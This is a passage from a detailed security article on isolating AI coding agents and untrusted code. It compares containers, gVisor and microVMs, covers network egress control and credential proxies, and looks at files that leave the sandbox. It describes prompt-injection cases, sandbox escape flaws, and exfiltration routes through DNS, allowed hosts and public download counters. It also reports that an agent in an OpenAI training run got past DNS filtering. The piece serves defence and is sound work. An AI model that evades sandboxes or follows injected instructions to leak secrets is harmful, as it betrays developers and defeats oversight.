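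Depthfirst's conclusion is right for mutually hostile tenants, meaning customers who don't trust each other but run code on the same machine. If a cloud provider separated them only with containers, an attacker could rent space on the same machine as the victims. The attacker could then try repeatedly to break out, wait for the next kernel flaw, and reach many customers with one escape. Companies whose shared build servers run code from outside contributors face a similar risk.

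A single developer's laptop has no other tenants, but it may well run hostile code, so the kernel still matters. Without a container, a test from the stranger's library can read the registry token by opening a file, whereas in a narrow container it would need a working exploit for the laptop's kernel or container runtime. The malicious Nx packages' search for secrets would have failed in a container that held none, and the container would not have had to withstand an attack on the kernel.

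That advantage shrinks when a reliable exploit is public and the laptop is unpatched, because an attacker can then add the exploit to a malicious package with little effort. The advantage also depends on settings that Docker leaves to the user. Sarai reports that the developers of LXC, another container system, consider containers without user namespaces fundamentally insecure, so they don't treat escapes from them as security flaws.

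To test the stranger's library, the developer should use an image from a trusted source, run the tests under an ordinary account in a rootless container, and keep the default system-call filter. The container should have no added capabilities, no control socket and no secrets, and it should share only the library's folder with the host. The developer should also install kernel and runc updates promptly.

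In late September 2026, a developer on an affected Ubuntu release could have followed all of this advice and still been running a kernel with a public container escape, because Ubuntu had not released an update. Depthfirst recommends microVMs for untrusted code because each has its own kernel. An exploit for CVE-2026-80521 run inside a microVM would give the attacker control of that kernel, but the attacker would need a second flaw to reach the laptop. However, iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reports an escape from a microVM through a flaw in the host's kernel.

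## User-space kernels and microVMs

A container gives a test direct access to the host laptop's kernel, but two other designs put a second kernel between the test and the host kernel. A user-space kernel, such as Google's gVisor, the best known, is an ordinary program that answers the test's system calls in place of the host kernel. A microVM has its own kernel, which the processor's virtualisation features separate from the host. Several products run their microVMs with Firecracker, a program that Amazon built for its Lambda cloud service.

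### One system call, three routes

Suppose a test from the stranger's library asks to read a file.

In an ordinary container, the host kernel handles the entire system call. It checks the call against the container's system-call filter, checks the test's permissions and copies the data into the test's memory. The container runtime, runc, set up these restrictions before the test started and plays no part in the call.

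In gVisor, the call takes a longer route:

1. gVisor intercepts the call and hands it to the Sentry, the part of gVisor that imitates a Linux kernel.
2. The Sentry looks up the file in its own records and checks whether the test may read it.
3. If the Sentry doesn't already hold the data, it makes a system call of its own to the host kernel.

The Sentry also runs behind a filter. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026), a comparison of five products, found that this filter allows 84 system calls. To attack the host kernel, a hostile test would normally have to take over the Sentry first, and could then use only those 84 calls.

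In a Firecracker microVM, the test talks to a real Linux kernel, called the guest kernel:

1. The guest kernel receives the call and checks the test's permissions.
2. If the data is already in the virtual machine's memory, the guest kernel returns it without involving the host's file system.
3. Otherwise, the guest kernel asks its virtual disk for the data. The request passes through KVM, the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines, to the Firecracker process on the host.
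4. Firecracker reads the data from the host file that serves as the virtual disk. Its own filter allows 55 system calls.

| Design | What answers the test's call | What must work correctly to protect the host |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host kernel | The host kernel, for every call that the container's filter allows |
| gVisor | The Sentry | The Sentry or, if an attacker takes it over, its filter and the host-kernel code it can still reach |
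| Firecracker microVM | The guest kernel | The processor's virtualisation, KVM and Firecracker's virtual devices; Firecracker's filter limits the damage if those devices fail |

The guest kernel is not in the last column because the host can stay safe even if an attacker fully controls the guest kernel. For example, Andronchik and Lokhmakov report that Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that attackers began exploiting in April 2026, affects containers directly, affects a microVM only through the guest kernel, and largely doesn't affect gVisor. But neither microVMs nor gVisor remove the host kernel entirely, which is why the Firecracker breakout that iTnews reported was possible.

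### Five products on one test machine

Andronchik and Lokhmakov published their comparison as a preprint in May 2026. Both list fellows.tech as an affiliation, and Andronchik also lists orbitalab.dev. They released their test code so that others could repeat the measurements.

All five products ran on a single server with Ubuntu 24.04, each with its default settings. The threat model has one operator running hostile code on infrastructure that the operator trusts. It excludes attacks between customers who share a machine, and side channels, through which code infers secrets from effects such as timing. This threat model is fairly close to the situation of the developer with the stranger's library.

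One measurement counted the different system calls that each sandbox made to the host kernel during a heavy workload that loaded two large Python data libraries 100 times. In another, a program inside each sandbox tried to reach 14 attack primitives, which are kernel features that past exploits used as building blocks.

| Product | Engine that isolates the code | Type | Distinct host system calls | Reachable primitives, out of 14 |
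|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor | microVM | 8 | 12 |
| e2b | Firecracker | microVM | 13 | 7 |
| microsandbox | libkrun | microVM | 25 | 11 |
| gVisor | gVisor's own | User-space kernel | 41 | 5 |
| daytona | runc | Container | 62 | 11 |

The system-call counts match the designs. A microVM needs few kinds of host call because the guest kernel handles most requests itself. But the workload was harmless, so the counts reflect each sandbox's normal behavior, not the most that a hostile program could make it do. The system-call filters are better evidence of that limit. Firecracker and gVisor had filters on every thread, arrakis had them on 32 of its 33 threads, and microsandbox and daytona had none.

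On the second measurement, arrakis did slightly worse than daytona, the container product, with 12 primitives to daytona's 11. The default arrakis image lets ordinary programs inside the virtual machine use KVM, which exposes more of the virtualisation code and probably lets them start further virtual machines. Andronchik and Lokhmakov confirmed with read-only requests that KVM was available, but did not try to create a virtual machine. Without this access, arrakis would also have scored 11.

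A microVM can score as badly as a container because "reachable" means only that some kernel accepted the request and passed it to the relevant code, which may have no unpatched flaw. That kernel is usually the guest's in a microVM but the host's in a container, so microsandbox and daytona carry very different risks even though both score 11.

The guest's own configuration is a more likely cause of e2b's lower score than Firecracker's strict filter, which Andronchik and Lokhmakov blame. That filter restricts the Firecracker process on the host, but a guest program's system calls go to the guest kernel, as they note elsewhere. The e2b image also gives ordinary users access to few devices.

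daytona's results don't represent a carefully configured container either. Its software starts every container in privileged mode, which turns off Docker's default system-call filter and several other protections. The narrow container recommended for the stranger's library keeps them.

### Why there is no single winner

A strict filter doesn't show how many bugs remain in the code an attacker can still reach. Firecracker had the shortest list of allowed calls that Andronchik and Lokhmakov could measure, yet in 2026 its developers disclosed two flaws that could affect the host. One was in a virtual device, and the other was in the jailer, a helper program that confines Firecracker.

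Across the 24 months to May 2026, the comparison counts four escape flaws in runc, two in Firecracker, one in Cloud Hypervisor and none in gVisor. Some of these are only potential escapes, since nobody had published a complete attack. libkrun had no published flaws of any kind, but it also had no public fuzzing (feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to expose bugs), so Andronchik and Lokhmakov treat it as unmeasured. gVisor's record is more informative because Google fuzzes gVisor continuously and publishes the results.

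They divide the choice between products into four questions:

1. How hard is it for hostile code to escape?
2. What can the code learn about the host without escaping?
3. Can the operator add further restrictions?
4. Do security fixes arrive promptly?

No product did well on all four. Only gVisor passed on escape without reservations, but it exposed the host's total memory and hardware model to the code inside. e2b and microsandbox exposed nothing in the same 28 checks, while daytona, which did well on security fixes, exposed ten details, including the serial numbers of the host's disks.

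Andronchik and Lokhmakov refuse to combine these results into one ranking because the results have no common unit. An operator who fears an escape should weigh them differently from one who mainly wants prompt fixes. They have not yet examined how each product handles secrets and network access, and they think those results could reverse a ranking.

### Patch delay

A fix in an engine protects users only once their product includes it. Most of these products bundle a particular version of their engine, which somebody has to update. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that engine developers almost always released a fix by the day they disclosed the flaw, but products varied much more in when they delivered it.

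| Product | Engine updates as of May 2026 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Users can follow its latest releases | No added delay |
| daytona | Came with Docker's current release | Included the recent runc fixes |
| microsandbox | Every one to three months | No published libkrun flaw to measure against |
| e2b, self-hosted | Reportedly none for 399 days | Lacked a Firecracker fix for at least 44 days |
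| e2b, hosted by the company | Not public | Unknown |
| arrakis | None for at least 471 days | Missed 12 releases, two of which fixed serious flaws |

The developers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor normally publish the warning and the fix together, so the engines' near-zero delay does not measure how long the developers worked on the fix in private.

gVisor's developers do things in a different order. They released fixes for four recent flaws between 165 and 458 days before the flaws received public identifiers. Users who install every release benefit from this, but a company that updates only after a public warning would have run the vulnerable version for months.

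arrakis shows how a product can waste a strong design. One of the fixes it lacked was for a Cloud Hypervisor flaw whose advisory warned of a full escape from the virtual machine. That fix was only a week old at the time of the study, but arrakis had also gone 90 days without a fix for a flaw that could expose host data. daytona had the opposite problem, since it delivered current patches to containers whose main restrictions it had switched off. These versions are a snapshot, and any of the products may have changed since.

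For a developer choosing a sandbox, the date of the engine's last update therefore matters as much as the engine's type. Host kernel updates still matter, because KVM is part of that kernel.

### Start-up and running costs

Stronger isolation is of little use if developers turn it off because it is too slow. Docker advertises microVM sandboxes that "start in seconds", and its *Why MicroVMs* (2026) calls start-up fast, but neither source gives a measurement. Firecracker has a widely quoted start-up time of 125 milliseconds and a memory overhead below 5 MB. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) warns that these figures don't apply to Docker's product, which uses different software to run its microVMs.

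That post describes a small test by its writer, one of the expert users Docker promotes as "Captains", who built the same website on a laptop and inside a Docker sandbox.

| Where the build ran | Time |
|---|---|
| Directly on the laptop | 1 minute 44.6 seconds |
| Inside the microVM | 1 minute 28.6 seconds |

The writer attributes the microVM's apparent advantage to normal variation between runs. One build on one machine suggests that a microVM's overhead need not be large for a long job, but it can't establish that there is none. The writer expects start-up time to add up when somebody creates dozens of sandboxes a minute for short tasks.

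A component of the website failed in the sandbox because it was built for a different memory page size, and the writer spent 30 minutes finding the cause. Docker's sandboxes also keep separate copies of the container images they download, which uses more disk space.

A virtual machine also needs a memory allocation. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests, the default was roughly 0.5 GB for e2b and microsandbox but 19 GB for arrakis. These figures are the memory visible to the guest, and the host may have used less.

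gVisor's main cost comes from the extra work on system calls. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, notes that it slows programs that make many of them, but reports no measurements. Installing JavaScript packages can involve thousands of small files, so a developer should time a real installation before choosing gVisor. Some programs may also fail, because the Sentry rejects a few Linux features, including the io_uring interface that Docker's default filter blocks.

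Companies that start many sandboxes can reduce the wait by preparing them in advance. Podala Narasimha describes a Kubernetes project that keeps a pool of sandboxes ready. The idle sandboxes still use resources.

### Docker's "no path back to the host"

Docker Sandboxes, which Docker launched in April 2026, runs each coding agent in a microVM with its own copy of Docker. The agent can build and start containers without access to the laptop's Docker daemon. This is an advantage over an ordinary container because the developer doesn't need to share the daemon's dangerous control socket.

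Docker claimed in its announcement that the microVM has "no path back to the host". It also said that the developer sets the rules for files, network access and secrets before the agent starts, and that the agent doesn't enforce them. That is a good design, but it limits what can cross the microVM's boundary rather than blocking everything.

Docker's *Security model* lists three things that can cross back to the host: changes to the project's files, connections to permitted network addresses, and changes to shared agent instructions if the developer has made them writable. Docker's *Isolation layers* adds that code in the sandbox can write text to the host's clipboard. It also says that the agent has no path to the host's Docker daemon. An earlier Docker post makes the more defensible claim that this kind of isolation "significantly reduces host risk".

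A stronger kernel boundary does not protect a secret that is already inside the microVM. Docker uses a credential proxy for model API keys, so code in the sandbox can't read them, although it may still be able to use the model through the proxy. But the agent can read a password in the project's .env file. Docker also forwards the developer's SSH agent by default, so any process in the sandbox can use it to log in to other machines.

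The boundary also cannot detect stolen data in a permitted connection. Docker's *Local policy* describes a "Balanced" setting that blocks most addresses but allows code hosts, package managers and common cloud services. These services include Azure Blob Storage, where an attacker could rent space. Docker warns that agents could use permitted domains to send data out.

By default, the sandbox can write directly to the project folder, and the developer's own tools may run those files after the agent has finished. Docker's clone mode instead gives the agent a private copy, and changes reach the host only when the developer fetches them. The agent can still read everything in the original repository, including files that Git ignores.

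The claim also assumes that the software enforcing these rules works. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) describes a flaw that let sandboxed code write to a host folder shared as read-only. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) lists versions 0.35.0 to 0.38.0 as affected. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* records another flaw, fixed in version 0.50.0, that let a repository's Git settings make Docker's tools run a program on the host. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) describes a gap in the network rules.

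These flaws were all in the code that shares files, handles Git or filters connections across the virtual machine's boundary, so an attacker could exploit them without breaking the virtual machine itself. The virtual machine may still be breakable. It runs on software that Docker wrote from scratch, which Andronchik and Lokhmakov did not test.

The next table applies Docker's documented behavior to the example machine. In the default setup, the developer starts the agent in the private project's folder. In the tighter setup, the developer gives the agent only the stranger's library, uses clone mode and turns off SSH forwarding. For both setups, the table assumes that the sandbox works as documented and that the developer adds no secrets.

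| Asset | Default setup | Tighter setup |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud key | Absent, unless a project file contains it | Absent |
| Database password | Absent, unless a project file contains it | Absent |
| Package-registry token | Absent | Absent |
| SSH agent socket | Usable through forwarding | Unavailable |
| Model API key | Unreadable, but the proxy adds it to requests | Unreadable, but the proxy adds it to requests |
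| Private source code | Readable and writable | Absent |
| Integrity of the host's files | Protected outside the project folder, with a few exceptions | Protected until the developer fetches and uses the changes |

The narrow container exposes fewer assets than the default microVM because it never receives the SSH socket, but with the microVM, a flaw in the Linux kernel's ordinary system calls no longer gives direct access to the laptop. The developer can get both benefits by using the tighter setup for the library's own tests and keeping local MCP servers out of it, since Docker runs those on the host.

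## Network egress control

A microVM can keep hostile code off the laptop, but that code can still send a password to an attacker over an ordinary web connection. Egress control limits where sandboxed code can connect. It comes in four grades, which differ in how much they can check before letting data out.

| Grade | What the control can check | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Open network | Nothing | Nothing about where data goes |
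| Hostname allowlist | The name and port that the program asks for | Connections go only to servers found under approved names |
| Decrypting proxy with rules | The whole request, including its path and contents | Only requests that match the rules leave |
| No network | Nothing, because there are no connections to check | The code can't exchange data over the network while it runs |

### How each grade handles a request

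On an open network, which Docker gives containers by default, the kernel forwards each connection to whatever address the program asks for.

A hostname allowlist needs a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections for the code inside. In Claude Code's Bash sandbox, which Anthropic documents in detail, a web request from a test takes four steps:

1. The test asks the proxy for a connection to a named host.
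2. The proxy compares the name with the allowlist.
3. If the name is on the list, the proxy looks up its numeric address and connects to it.
4. The test and the server set up encryption between themselves, and the proxy passes along data that it can't read.

Claude Code directs programs to the proxy through environment variables such as HTTPS_PROXY. A hostile program can ignore those variables, but on Linux it runs in a network namespace with no other way out, so it can't connect without the proxy. On a machine with an ordinary network connection, it could ignore the variables and connect directly. The guarantee requires that the sandbox has no other route out, that the proxy compares hostnames correctly, and that DNS lookups return the right addresses.

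The guarantee also depends on who can add hosts to the allowlist. Users normally approve each new host in Claude Code, but in auto mode a classifier approves hosts for one command at a time. In the mode that skips permission prompts, commands can reach any host that the user hasn't specifically denied. The strictAllowlist setting refuses every unlisted host in all of these modes, and Claude Code ignores a repository's attempt to change it.

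A decrypting proxy goes further by placing itself inside the encrypted connection. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Network Proxy*, describes how Codex's optional version works:

1. The proxy intercepts the program's request for an encrypted connection.
2. It creates a certificate for the requested site, which the program accepts because the sandbox trusts the proxy's certificate authority.
3. It decrypts the request and checks it against the rules.
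4. It blocks the request, or encrypts it again and forwards it to the real site.

The proxy can now tell a download from an upload, or one project on a site from another. Codex also has a "limited" mode that blocks methods such as POST, which programs use to send data, but Vaughan notes that the proxy can't see the method in encrypted traffic unless decryption is on.

Network controls guarantee only that traffic follows their rules, and a permitted request can still carry a secret. Decrypting traffic doesn't by itself filter it. For example, Claude Code has an experimental setting that decrypts requests so that the proxy can insert credentials, but Anthropic states that this doesn't add any filtering of their contents. Decryption also requires installing the proxy's certificate in the sandbox, and a program that accepts only its own list of certificates will fail.

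A sandbox with no network access has no outside connections to filter. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, network access is off by default for commands that Codex runs in its standard sandbox on a developer's machine. Code in such a sandbox cannot reach the network if the kernel works correctly and the sandbox contains no socket leading to a program that does have network access.

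Even then, a test can print a secret. The agent reads the output and normally sends it to the company that runs its model. If the agent also follows malicious instructions in text it has read, it could pass the secret to a web tool that runs outside the sandbox. For example, Claude Code's list of allowed domains doesn't limit its WebFetch tool.

### Controlling name resolution

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates the names programs use, such as registry.npmjs.org, into the numeric addresses networks use to deliver data. If a firewall filters connections but leaves DNS open, data can still escape through DNS lookups.

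DNS servers pass each lookup from the machine to the server responsible for the domain, and an attacker can run that server for a domain they own. Text in the requested name therefore reaches the attacker even if the firewall blocks the connection that would normally follow. The Press Trust of India reported in September 2026 that OpenAI said an agent in a training run had got past DNS filtering.

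Whoever controls the DNS record of an approved name can also point it at a private service on the laptop, or at a cloud machine's metadata service, which may hand out credentials. Anthropic says Claude Code's proxy now looks up each approved name itself and refuses to connect if the name resolves only to local addresses. Before version 2.1.284, it connected to whatever address came back. An approved name can still resolve to a private address on an office network, and the proxy skips the check when a corporate proxy does the lookup.

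The safest arrangement gives the sandbox no DNS access. Anthropic describes a container that starts without a network and reaches a proxy on the host through a shared socket. DNS lookups inside the container fail, so the proxy can approve a hostname before it is resolved.

Some firewalls instead filter by IP address. Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem* examines a container template from Anthropic that looked up its approved hosts at start-up and then allowed connections to the addresses it found. Many websites can share one address, so approving it for one site may let code reach others. The template also let programs connect to any address on port 22, which SSH uses.

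### A permitted hostname is not a permitted recipient

GitHub, npm and the large cloud storage services each serve many customers through a few hostnames. If the allowlist includes one of these services, hostile code can send data to an account the attacker has opened there. Removing the developer's credentials from the sandbox doesn't prevent this, because the code can include the attacker's own credentials. A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic can't distinguish the attacker's account from the developer's.

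In May 2026, Anthropic's documentation listed among the sandbox's benefits that code "cannot exfiltrate data to attacker-controlled servers". Even if that is true, an attacker could still receive the data through an account on someone else's server. On the same page, Anthropic warned about broad domains such as github.com.

Anthropic warns that sandboxed code may also be able to reach hosts that aren't on the allowlist through a technique called domain fronting. An encrypted web request names its destination twice, once to the proxy and once inside the encrypted part, which only the server can read. Some large hosting networks deliver the request according to the inner name, so code may be able to give the proxy an allowed hostname while the request goes to a different host.

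GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which works on repositories in temporary machines run by GitHub, shows how broad a practical allowlist can be. Its firewall is on by default. According to GitHub, the recommended list includes:

- package registries for twelve programming languages
- container registries, including Docker Hub and those of Amazon and Microsoft
- software repositories for common versions of Linux
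- certificate authorities
- sites that supply web browsers for automated testing.

An agent needs many of the domains on the recommended list to build ordinary projects, but the public registries also accept uploads from anyone with an account. An administrator can replace the list with narrower rules. A rule for a domain covers all its subdomains, while a rule for a web address covers only one path on one host, so a company could permit its own project's folder on a shared server without permitting the whole server.

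The firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool. It doesn't apply to MCP servers or to the setup steps that prepare the machine, so this firewall doesn't restrict a hostile package that runs during setup. GitHub acknowledges that sophisticated attacks may bypass it and says it "should not be considered a comprehensive security solution", which is a fair description of a broad hostname list. The firewall also helps with detection by adding a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it.

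GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (April 2026) announced that administrators can control the agent's firewall across all their repositories. The default still leaves the settings to each repository, so a company that wants a single policy has to set it at the organization level.

### Public counters and short secrets

A flaw in Claude Code, CVE-2026-54316, shows that an approved service can leak data even if nobody uploads anything to it. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the public record of the flaw, explains that the WebFetch tool had pre-approved all of huggingface.co, a site for sharing AI models. The tool could therefore fetch any page there without asking the user, including an attacker's pages. Hugging Face publishes download counts. An attacker who could put text in the agent's input could get it to make requests that changed these counts, and so use them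 to leak data that the agent could read.

The record appeared in June 2026, and Elad Meged of Novee Security, who found the flaw, presented the details at the Black Hat conference in August. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that this was the last of three flaws Meged found in Claude Code's GitHub Action, each after Anthropic had patched the one before. Anthropic fixed the counter flaw in version 2.1.163.

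WebFetch runs outside the Bash sandbox, so the sandbox's proxy didn't fail here, but a hostname allowlist that included Hugging Face would have had the same weakness. Blocking uploads wouldn't have helped either, because the requests were ordinary downloads. Hosted Codex lets users limit the agent to read-only HTTP methods when they turn on its internet access. Willison considered OpenAI's approach sensible, and it does block simple uploads, but a program can still send information out by choosing what to read.

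A limit on the amount of outgoing data doesn't solve this problem for short secrets. Consider a key of 40 characters, each chosen from 64 symbols, which is the form of an Amazon secret key:

- 64 is 2 to the power of 6, so each character holds at most 6 bits.
- 40 characters × 6 bits = 240 bits, or 30 bytes.

A limit of one megabyte per session leaves room for more than 33,000 such keys. Sending one key at one bit per request would take 240 requests, and installing a large JavaScript project can take more than that. At one bit per minute, sending the key would take four hours.

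A strict limit on outbound data could keep most of a private codebase in the sandbox, since ten megabytes of code amount to 80 million bits before compression. A key is so much smaller that it could still get out, so the developer needs to keep it out of the sandbox or cut off the network entirely.

### Fetching with the network and testing without it

An agent usually needs the network to install a library's dependencies, but hostile code with a network connection can send out whatever it has read. The developer can separate the two:

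1. Fetch. In a sandbox that can reach the package registry but holds no secrets, the package manager downloads the dependencies. Install scripts, Git dependencies and builds from source stay off.
2. Disconnect. Something outside the sandbox removes its network access.
3. Build and test. The agent compiles anything that needs compiling, runs the necessary install scripts and then runs the tests, all offline.

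Fetching dependencies in a sandbox with network access, then running the code without it, guarantees that no code from the repository or its dependencies runs while a connection is available, as long as the package manager runs none of it during the fetch. PackageGate showed that ignore-scripts alone didn't ensure this for npm. The fetch sandbox should therefore contain only the files needed to identify the dependencies, and not the private project. It should also use the developer's own package-manager settings, because the repository's settings may name a different registry.

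If a test later needs another package, the developer should fetch it in a fresh sandbox. Reconnecting the old one would give network access to any hostile process still running there, or to code that a test planted in a file the package manager uses.

OpenAI's hosted Codex uses a looser version of this method. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that the agent runs offline by default, but hostile code in a dependency can still run during setup, when the network is on. A developer can get closer to the strict version by writing a setup script that only downloads packages and disables their scripts.

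Some projects don't work this way without changes:

| Kind of project | Why the two-phase method breaks it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that call a live outside service | The tests run offline | Use a local imitation of the service |
| Packages whose install scripts download programs | The scripts run after the network has gone | Put the programs in the sandbox image beforehand |
| Tests that start a database in a container | The database's image is missing | Download the image during the fetch |
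| Python packages with no wheel | pip may have to run build code to find the dependencies | Build a wheel in a separate sandbox without secrets |
| Java projects that use Gradle | The build file is itself a program that determines the dependencies | Find the dependencies in a separate sandbox without secrets |

*Codex internet access not working*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, gives an example of the first kind. A developer's end-to-end tests couldn't reach an outside service, Alpaca, from Codex. The reply pointed out that the web-request function in Node.js ignores proxy settings by default, which can cause problems even with an allowlist. Anthropic notes that Node.js 24 and later have an option to change this.

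According to Anthropic, most database drivers can't connect from Claude Code's sandbox even to an approved host, because they open their own connections instead of using the proxy. On Linux, a test can still use a server that it starts inside the sandbox, so many test suites that need a small database or web server can run offline.

### Credential proxies

Some work can't be done offline, such as sending requests to the agent's model or pushing a patch to GitHub. A credential proxy lets the agent make authenticated requests without holding the secret. Anthropic has added a version of this to Claude Code's sandbox, called masking, which works as follows:

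1. The developer's settings name a secret and the hosts that may receive it.
2. Claude Code gives commands in the sandbox a placeholder in place of the secret, with a new placeholder for each session.
3. A command makes a request that contains the placeholder.
4. The proxy, outside the sandbox, decrypts the request and checks its destination.
5. If the destination may receive the secret, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value, encrypts the request again and forwards it.

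A masked secret's real value never enters the command's environment, so a test that logs environment variables reveals only the placeholder. Environment scrubbing would also keep the value out, but commands that need it to log in would then fail. A repository can't use its own settings to choose where a masked secret goes, because Claude Code accepts those settings only from the user, the command line or an administrator.

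If the developer doesn't list which hosts may receive a secret, the proxy inserts it into requests to every allowed domain. A service that repeats or publishes what it receives could then reveal the secret, so each secret should go only to the host that needs it. The developer can also mask a secret inside a file by supplying a pattern that matches it. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default leaves the real file readable on Linux. Anthropic recommends blocking the file instead when the pattern might miss the secret.

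For some services, the proxy has to do more than substitute the real credential. Amazon's cloud expects a program to sign each request with its secret key, so the proxy has to recalculate the signature with the real key, which it can't do for some kinds of upload. The database password on the example machine is also a poor fit for this approach because most database drivers don't send web requests through the proxy.

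A credential proxy can also avoid decrypting traffic if programs send requests to it directly. Anthropic suggests this for the model API key. The agent sends its model requests to a local proxy, which adds the key and forwards them.

If the settings and proxy are correct, code in the sandbox can't read the secret, so it can't steal it for use elsewhere or after the session ends. But the code can still use the secret through any request the proxy permits. Hostile code could, for example, run up a bill for model use, or publish a package if the proxy allows publishing with the registry token. The SSH agent on the example machine has the same limitation.

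To limit misuse, the proxy has to check what each request would do. For example, Anthropic says that in the hosted version of Claude Code, the Git program in the sandbox holds a credential that works only with the proxy. Before attaching the real GitHub token, the proxy checks that credential and the contents of the Git operation, for instance to make sure it pushes only to the configured branch. Hostile code could still push bad changes to that branch, but it couldn't overwrite the others.

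How a proxy inserts a secret also affects whether code can use somebody else's account. If the proxy replaces only its own placeholder, a request that already contains an attacker's key can pass through unchanged and deliver data to the attacker's account at the same service. A proxy that overwrites any key it receives prevents this, because every request then uses the developer's account.

### Whether egress control matters most

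Formal argues that sandboxing coding agents is a networking problem. It sells a proxy for controlling access to services, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but there is a good argument for it. To steal a secret, code must read it and then get it to the attacker. It is difficult to stop code from reading private source code that the agent has to work with, but the agent's tests can often run without a network.

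Egress control also works regardless of what persuaded the agent to run the code. In *Steerability via constraints*, Winninger (2026) proposes running agents in a virtual machine with a small allowlist, arguing that no instruction in a prompt can switch off such a restriction. He presents this as a design in progress and didn't test the network controls. Other experiments give some indirect support. Having no network would have stopped the direct transfers that Zhu and colleagues measured, and would have prevented the setup script in Hall and Engelbrecht's demonstration from fetching its harmful command.

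Egress control can't protect the host's files, because code doesn't need a network connection to delete them or change a start-up script. It also depends on something else protecting those files, because code that can write outside the sandbox may be able to get around the network restriction. It could plant code that another program later runs with full network access, and the planted code could then send out the stolen data. Anthropic gives this as a second reason to combine file and network restrictions.

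Network egress control also does not protect the code that the agent returns. Anthropic warns that a sandbox with write access to the project can still modify that code, whatever the network rules are. A hostile test could add a back door to the private project while offline, and the back door could connect to the attacker once the developer ran the project normally.

File isolation should come first because egress control can fail without it. After that, egress control is probably the most valuable addition if the sandbox contains anything private. It matters less if the sandbox holds only the stranger's public library, although an open network would still let hostile code attack other machines or download more malware.

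For the library's own tests, the developer should fetch the dependencies through an allowlist containing only the package registry, then run the tests with no network. Running offline matters more when the agent adapts the private project to use the library, because the sandbox then contains both hostile code and private source code. The agent can run outside the sandbox and reach its model through a credential proxy, with its web tools turned off for the session.

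## Files and patches that leave the sandbox

Even a sandbox with no network access and no secrets has to return the patch the developer wants. The sandbox limits what programs can do inside it, but not what happens when a program on the developer's laptop later opens the returned files.

Suppose a test from the stranger's library runs in a container that shares the private project's folder with the laptop. The test writes a settings file there, which the container allows. The developer's editor then reads the file and starts a program named in it. This program runs on the laptop under the developer's account, so it can read the registry token and use the SSH agent, even though the container enforced every rule correctly.

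This can happen while the agent is still working, because an editor with the shared folder open may read a new file moments after the test writes it.

### What comes back

| Output | What uses it later | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Source changes | The finished program | The new code may contain a back door |
| Dependency lockfile | The package manager, at the next installation | A changed entry can make it download a different package |
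| Build products | Anyone who runs the compiled program | The program may not match its source code |
| Editor and Git configuration | The developer's editor and Git | Some settings name programs to start |
| Caches | The next build | The build tool may reuse a stored result that hostile code has altered |
| Instruction files, such as AGENTS.md | The next agent session | The model may follow instructions that hostile code wrote |

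The fingerprints in a lockfile don't protect against changes to the lockfile itself. Hostile code can replace a package's address and fingerprint together, so the next installation will check the attacker's package against the attacker's fingerprint.

Output can also carry secrets out of a sandbox that has no network. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* describes how this happens by accident. When a developer tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, the agent saves the whole command, including any password in it, to a settings file in the project folder. The security company Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of such files on GitHub, containing 2,539 secrets. Claude Code tries to make Git ignore the file, but this doesn't help if somebody has already committed it. A hostile test could deliberately copy a secret into a project file and rely on the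 developer to publish it.

### Host programs that act on an agent's files

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven flaws that the security company Pillar found in four products: Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent; OpenAI's Codex; Google's Gemini CLI; and Google's Antigravity, a development environment built around agents. Generally, the agent writes a file it is allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox then runs the file or acts on its settings. The harm an agent can do therefore "includes everything the agent can write that the host later trusts".

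| Product | Which boundary failed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The agent could change the project's copy of Python, which an editor extension ran outside the sandbox | Fixed |
| Cursor | The rules protected Git's settings folder by name, but Git can use a folder with another name | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The agent could write hook settings, and the hooks ran outside the sandbox | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
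| Antigravity | The agent could write an editor task that the host later ran | Severity lowered |
| Antigravity | The macOS sandbox allowed everything that its denylist left out | Severity lowered |
| Codex | A list of safe commands approved a Git command by name, without checking its options | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a bounty |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | The agent could reach Docker's control socket | Fixed |

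Cohen and colleagues say almost every case followed the general pattern, but only the first four flaws in the table clearly did. In the other three, the sandbox or its exceptions directly gave the agent too much access, so protecting settings files would not have been enough.

Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their severity because an attacker would have to deceive the developer or get them to trust a repository containing a prompt injection. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Google did not patch either flaw. Google's reasoning may hold for a developer who opens only colleagues' projects, but someone who uses an agent to try out strangers' code routinely trusts repositories that could contain a prompt injection.

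Pillar sells a product that records when a program on the host runs something an agent wrote, so it benefits from the conclusion that a sandbox is not enough. But Cursor and OpenAI fixed flaws that Pillar reported, which is good evidence that the flaws were real.

Cohen and colleagues recommend running helper programs, such as editor extensions, under the same restrictions as the agent where possible. This deals with the cause better than protecting individual files does. If the Python extension had run inside Cursor's sandbox, the altered copy of Python would have gained no new access.

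### Instructions passed from one Codex run to the next

The program that reads an agent's files can be another agent. In August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security also presented a flaw of this kind in OpenAI's own repository. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* identifies the affected workflow as issue deduplication, an automated job that looks for bug reports describing the same problem. It ran Codex twice in one workspace:

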